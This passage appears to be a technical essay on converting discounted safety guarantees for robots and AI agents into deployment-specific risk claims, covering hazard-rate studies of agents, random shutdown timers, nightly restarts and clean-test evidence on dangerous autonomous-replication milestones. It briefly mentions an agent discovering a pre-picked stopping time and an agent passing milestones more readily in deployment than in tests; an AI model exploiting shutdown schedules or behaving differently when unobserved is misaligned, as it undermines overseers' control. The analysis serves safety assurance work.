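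But a falling rate in the combined log doesn't show that the individual rates are constant. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, prove that combining groups whose failure rates all rise can produce a combined rate that falls. In one of their examples, 70% of items have a rising rate and 30% have a constant one. The combined rate starts to fall while about half of the items with the rising rate are still working. Shifts at different warehouses could combine like this, since a shift is more likely to end the longer it has lasted. The engineer has to examine each site's runs separately, and even one site may mix several kinds of job.

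### Do agents' failure rates change during a task?

The chance of failure during a run also depends on when the system tends to fail. If its failure rate is small and constant, the average run length is enough to estimate that chance. If the rate rises as a run goes on, long runs carry extra risk, and the estimate also requires knowing how run lengths are distributed.

The best evidence concerns task failures, which are different from unsafe events. An agent can give up on a programming problem without harming anyone, or solve it and delete somebody's files on the way. Most of the data come from METR, which measures how often AI agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time.

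In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. This would make sense if a task were a chain of small steps and any mistake made the whole task fail. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, and tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

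Ord abandoned this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at time t is proportional to t^(k−1). The rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is lower. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent's failure rate ten hours into a task would be 40% of its rate after one hour.

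This makes a large difference to reliability on short tasks. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks and the rate is constant, it should complete 99% of tasks that take a person 8.7 minutes. With k = 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks that take about half a minute.

A falling curve can also come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent's failure rate is constant within each group, with a half-life of ten hours for easy tasks and six minutes for hard ones. It completes 46.7% of one-hour tasks and 43.5% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks far safer than the first only because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks in the first hour.

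In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of success against task length can't be used to distinguish constant failure rates that differ between tasks from rates that rise during each task. If the curve has the shape METR usually fits and is not too steep, either kind of rate can produce it exactly, so measuring the curve more precisely doesn't help.

Running each task twice helps distinguish a mix of easy and hard tasks from a failure rate that really falls. In the example, the agent succeeds in both attempts at a one-hour task 43.5% of the time, because it tends to succeed twice on easy tasks. If all the tasks were equally difficult and the failure rate really fell, it would succeed twice only 0.467² = 21.8% of the time, where 0.467 is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

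The 43.5% is also the success rate for a single two-hour task, because at a constant failure rate two one-hour attempts carry the same risk as one two-hour attempt. If the failure rate rises during a task, two attempts are safer than one attempt twice as long, so they carry the same risk as a single task less than twice as long. If it falls, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long. Zhao uses this comparison to estimate whether failure rates rise or fall.

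The method found no evidence of falling rates in METR's records of individual runs, since no model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side that would indicate them. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, every interval from pairs of runs started at different times indicated rising rates. In the second release, the main analysis indicated rising rates for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

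The result also needs assumptions that the data can't check. Repeated runs must be independent given the task. If they share a fault, they succeed and fail together more often, which makes the failure rate seem to rise. A one-hour task must also behave like the first hour of a two-hour task. Otherwise, long tasks may be harder for agents than their length suggests, and an agent's failure rate needn't rise while it works. Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

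Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded failures step by step in a much simpler setting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, which counted as a failure, or keep waiting for two. Across 84,540 runs with eight mostly small or older models, 6.2% of agents failed at the first step. If that rate had held at every step, 72% would have failed by the end, but only 17.6% did.

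The pattern also varied by model, with a nearly flat failure rate for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, an early spike for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B. Even here, mixing may explain part of the overall fall in the failure rate. Agents told to act as children had almost nine times the odds of giving in at any step as agents playing adults, so the most impatient agents tended to drop out first.

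## How can a safety claim be restated to match the deployment?

The simplest way to restate a discounted guarantee is to drop the discount and give the chance of failure over a stated period, such as an eight-hour shift. That works when somebody knows how long the robot will run. Other forms suit other deployments:

| What we know about the deployment | What to state |
|---|---|
| The longest time a run can last | The chance of failing within that time |
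| How often runs end in each state | The chance of failing before the run ends |
| A typical run length, with some variation | The same, with the run divided into random phases |
| Only that sites differ | D(γ) for several values of γ |
| Nothing about when runs end | A limit on the failure rate per step or per hour |
| That we can end runs whenever we like | The original guarantee, with a real random timer |

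### A stated period

Let u(h, state) be the chance of failing within the next h steps. When h is 0, it is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. For larger h, u(h, state) is the average of u(h−1, next state). If the claim has to cover every policy, we use the action with the highest average. For the warehouse robot that carries on when degraded, the chance of failing within one step is 0.02 from the degraded state and 0 from the normal state. Within two steps, these rise to 0.0376 and 0.0002. Within a thousand steps, the chance from the normal state is 0.787, the same figure as earlier.

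Steps mean little to a manager, so the claim should give the period in hours and the length of a step. At 50 steps a second, calculating the probability for an eight-hour shift one step at a time takes 1.44 million passes. If the model is small and the policy is fixed, it is faster to square the table of one-step probabilities repeatedly. The first squaring gives the two-step probabilities, the second gives the four-step ones, and about 20 squarings plus a few multiplications cover the whole shift.

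This claim only requires evidence about the longest a run can last. The limit still holds if some runs end early, for whatever reason. The claim is therefore the best choice for most shifts and deadlines, as long as the model is accurate.

The transition probabilities are usually estimated from data, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) builds the uncertainty in those estimates into the recursion. Each pass uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data, so the result errs on the high side. One set of samples covers every policy in the class the paper considers, including one the engineer picks after seeing the data.

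Their constraint limits the chance that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. If the only cost is 1, charged at the first failure, this limits the chance of failing by a certain step. With γ = 0.999 and a budget of 0.001, a failure exceeds the budget only if it comes by step 6,904. In their analysis, the number of samples needed to certify safety is proportional to 1/(1−γ), so looking ten times as far ahead takes about ten times as much data. Halving the safety margin takes four times as much. They also prove that no method can certify safety with far fewer samples.

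### Measured stopping rates

If people stop the robot because of the state it is in, the longest possible run may be a poor guide to the risk. The engineer can instead reuse the earlier "ended" state and measure how often runs enter it from each other state.

Suppose a timer ends the warehouse robot's runs with probability 0.002 per step while it is normal. In the log, 1,000 of the 20,000 steps in the degraded state ended a run, a rate of 0.05. At these rates, the robot fails in 18.7% of its runs. The measured rate could be off by about 0.003, and using 0.047 raises the failure rate to 19.4%. The lower stopping rate is the safe one to use because more frequent stops can only reduce the chance of failing before the run ends.

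This method needs a record of the robot's state at every step, including steps when the robot was degraded but nobody noticed at the time. It also needs new measurements whenever the staff or their procedures change.

Some supervisors react to a series of events. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an observer who ends a run based on what has happened so far. Undesirable states add to a running cost that the agent can't see, and the method estimates these costs from the record of terminations. To model such a supervisor, the engineer has to include the running total in the state, for example by counting the steps the robot has spent degraded.

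### A deadline made of random phases

Many shifts last roughly a fixed time. Random stopping can represent these too if a run ends only after several random events. For shifts that average m = 1,000 steps, we can split the run into k phases and give it probability k/m of moving to the next phase at each step. The robot behaves as usual throughout, and the run ends when the last phase ends.

The average is still 1,000 steps, but long phases tend to offset short ones. A phase with exit probability p has variance (1−p)/p². Adding up k of these and dividing by m² gives

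(relative spread)² = 1/k − 1/m,

where the relative spread is the standard deviation of the run length divided by its average. While k is much smaller than m, the spread is close to 1/√k. Horváth (2003), in *Approximating non-Markovian Behaviour by Markovian Models*, proves that no other arrangement of k phases has a smaller spread, provided that a run can't return to a phase it has left. In continuous time, O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, extends a similar result to a stronger measure of variability.

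The next table shows how well this approximates a shift of exactly 1,000 steps. One robot always crashes at step 800, so its true risk is 100%. Another always crashes at step 1,200, after the shift is over, so its true risk is zero.

| Phases | Relative spread | Calculated risk, crash at step 800 | Calculated risk, crash at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary discounting) | 100% | 45% | 30% |
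| 4 | 50% | 60% | 29% |
| 25 | 20% | 85% | 16% |
| 100 | 9% | 99% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is exact because every phase lasts exactly one step. In continuous time, no finite number of phases can match a fixed delay exactly, and *Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems* (2018) warns that approximating one takes an extremely large number of states.

Using k phases multiplies the number of working states by k, because the model has to track the phase as well as the robot's state. *Phase Type and Matrix Exponential Distributions in Stochastic Modeling* (Horvath, Scarpa and Telek, 2016) calls the combined model an extended Markov chain. With 25 phases, the warehouse robot's two working states become 50, which is trivial, but a model with a million states becomes one with 25 million.

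For a fixed deadline, the backward recursion is exact and usually simpler than using phases, but phases can save time if the shift has very many steps. *Approximations for time-dependent distributions in Markovian fluid models* (Dendievel and Latouche, 2014) uses them to replace integral equations with linear ones. Similarly, for a robot with a fixed policy, an engineer could solve 25 sets of linear equations, starting with the last phase, instead of making 1.44 million passes of the recursion.

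Dendievel and Latouche also prove that their answer approaches the true one as the number of phases grows. The proof assumes that the probability changes smoothly around the deadline. That assumption fails if the deadline is step 1,000 and a robot always crashes at exactly that step. The calculated risk is then 47% with 25 phases and only 49% with 100.

Phases can also be arranged in parallel. *Age of Information with Age-Dependent Server Selection* (2025) lists fixed, uniform, geometric and mixed geometric durations as members of this family. The earlier fleet, with 90% short runs and 10% long ones, needs only two phases, and each run starts in one or the other.

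### Several values of γ

A developer who sells the same robot to many sites may not know how any of them will use it. If the developer publishes D(γ) at several values of γ, a site with random stopping can look up the value for its own rate, and a fleet can average the values over its runs. A site with fixed shifts of H steps can multiply each value by γ^(−H) and use the lowest result. For a system with a constant one-in-a-million chance of failure per step, this gives:

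| γ | D(γ) | Limit for 1,000 steps | Limit for 10,000 steps | Limit for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0027 | none | none |
| 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.011 | 0.027 | none |
| 0.99999 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Actual risk | | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

The tightest limit comes from the γ whose average run is about as long as the shift, and here it is just under three times the actual risk. In principle, the complete curve of D(γ) determines the distribution of failure times, because it is that distribution's probability generating function, but three rounded values are not enough to determine it.

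The table takes little extra work, since the developer only has to solve the same model again for each γ, though the highest γ takes the longest. But the table isn't useful for a site where the chance that a run ends depends on the robot's state in ways the developer didn't model.

### A failure rate

Another way to avoid assuming a particular deployment is to state a limit on the failure rate, which users can multiply by their own run length. If the chance of failing at the next step is at most p, whatever has happened so far, the chance of failing within H steps is at most 1 − (1−p)^H, which is never more than pH. With a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, 1,000 hours of work carry a risk of at most 1%. For runs of varying length, the earlier shortcut, p times the average length, is an upper limit on the risk per run. This holds even if a supervisor or the agent itself decides when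 to stop, as long as the decision depends only on what has already happened.

*TRACE* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the turns of a conversation with a language model. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, consider a model that stays safe with probability at least 0.95 on each turn, from any safe state. The guaranteed probability that the whole conversation stays safe is then 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50, and it stays above 0.9 for only two turns. Nobody can improve on these figures without further assumptions, because in some systems every turn carries a separate 5% risk.

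The main weakness of a failure rate is that it has to cover the worst state. The warehouse robot that carries on has a failure rate of 0.02 per step when degraded, which gives a limit of 87% over 100 steps, although the actual risk starting from normal is 13%. Using a longer unit of time brings the limit much closer to the actual risk. The robot has a 27% chance of failing within 100 steps when it starts degraded, so the limit can be restated as 27% per 100 steps.

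A failure rate therefore suits systems in which no state is much more dangerous than the others. Proving a low rate by testing alone takes a lot of testing. By the rule of thumb used earlier, proving a rate of at most one failure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of tests without a failure.

### Making the assumption true

The engineer can also keep the original guarantee and change the deployment by installing the random timer described earlier. The timer should draw a new random number at each step, because an agent might discover a stopping time picked in advance. This gives unusually strong evidence for the stopping rate, because an auditor can read the timer's code and compare it with the log.

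The stops can themselves cause accidents. If a delivery vehicle takes 50 steps a second and γ = 0.999, the timer stops it every 20 seconds on average, or 4,320 times a day. If one stop in 100,000 causes a rear-end collision, the stops alone create a 4.2% chance of a collision each day. With one stop a day, that chance falls to 0.001%, but the engineer then has to prove a bound on D(γ) for runs that last a day on average, which is much harder.

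The timer could wait for a safe moment, such as when the vehicle reaches a parking space or a software agent finishes updating a database. As with any slow shutdown, a delay of up to k steps can multiply the limit on the risk by γ^(−k). A one-minute delay raises the limit by less than 0.1% if the average run lasts a day, but multiplies it by 20 if the average run lasts 20 seconds.

Random stopping works well for software agents whose work is easy to interrupt and restart, but it is usually a bad choice for anything moving fast. Like any reset, it makes the safety claim true, but it doesn't lower the risk per hour if the failure rate is constant.

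### How many clean tests does a claim need?

These claims all depend on evidence that failures are rare. For AI agents, that evidence may be a series of tests with no failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a record proves about many attempts in deployment.

The bad outcome in their model is that an agent completes a dangerous task with several milestones, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and check whether it reaches that milestone. Their example uses a 2024 record in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed ten times at all four milestones of a task.

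If an agent had the same chance p of passing each milestone, it would fail all 40 tests with probability (1−p)^40. This is 2.5% at p = 0.088, so we can rule out a higher p with 97.5% confidence. Now suppose the agent makes B attempts in deployment, where one attempt means one try at one milestone, and every failure sends it back to the beginning. It then has to pass four milestones in a row. A streak of four can start at B−3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

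(B−3) × 0.088^4 ≈ (B−3) × 0.00006,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The proof also covers milestones with different probabilities, and a computer-assisted version reaches 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs four passes in total, not four in a row. The same 40 tests then cover only 10 attempts. Extra tests also help much less:

| Clean tests per milestone | Attempts covered if failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
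|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest plausible p. This divides p^4 by about 16, so the first column grows much faster than the second. To certify a million attempts at a risk of one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean tests if failure erases all progress and about 16 million if it doesn't. An agent that keeps its files and passwords across restarts, however often they happen, is probably closer to the second case.

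These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests can't confirm this. Suppose a task has two milestones, and there is a 5% chance that some hidden condition lets the agent pass both every time. Otherwise it always fails both. Each milestone then has a 5% chance of being passed. Multiplying these chances gives a 0.25% risk that the agent completes the task in two attempts, but the real risk is 5%, because the same condition determines both results.

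### One claim, three deployments

Take the claim "discounted failure value at most 0.001 with γ = 0.999", and suppose it describes a software agent that takes one step a minute. The proof covers every policy, but only from a clean start. If a random timer ends the runs, the claim could become:

> From a clean start, the agent has at most a 0.1% chance of failing before its run ends. A timer ends the run with probability 0.001 each minute, using random numbers that the agent can't read. Auditors checked the timer's code, and 500 logged runs lasted 1,000 minutes on average. Each time a run ends, the system cancels the agent's scheduled jobs and passwords and restores its files, notes and settings from a clean copy. Across 526 runs, or about a year of continuous work, the chance of at least one failure is at most 41%.

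The audit is the stronger evidence here, because an average over 500 such runs could easily be off by 9%.

With a nightly restart, a run lasts 1,440 steps, and γ^(−1440) is 4.2:

> From a clean start, the agent has at most a 0.42% chance of failing before the next nightly restart. We found no missed restarts in the log for the last 300 nights, so we are 95% confident that the chance of missing one is below 1%. Each restart cancels the agent's scheduled jobs and passwords and restores its files, notes and settings from a clean copy. If no restart fails, the total chance of failure is at most 12% over 30 nights and 79% over a year.

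This limit holds even if the agent can read the clock. If the staff miss one restart, the limit for that two-day run rises to 1.8%. A backward recursion over 1,440 steps would probably give a lower limit than converting the old guarantee.

For an agent that is always on, the original claim isn't enough, because it allows a certain failure at step 6,905, less than five days after the start. The developer would first have to prove the same bound from every safe state that the agent can reach. The claim could then become:

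> The operator has scheduled no shutdown, so this claim assumes a stopping rate of zero. Nothing restores the agent to a clean state. From any safe state it can reach, whatever files and notes it has built up, its chance of failing is at most 4.3% over the next 30 days and 41% over the next year.

To bring the yearly figure below 1%, the developer would have to lower the bound on D(0.999) from 0.001 to about 0.000019, and the new bound would again have to hold from every safe state.
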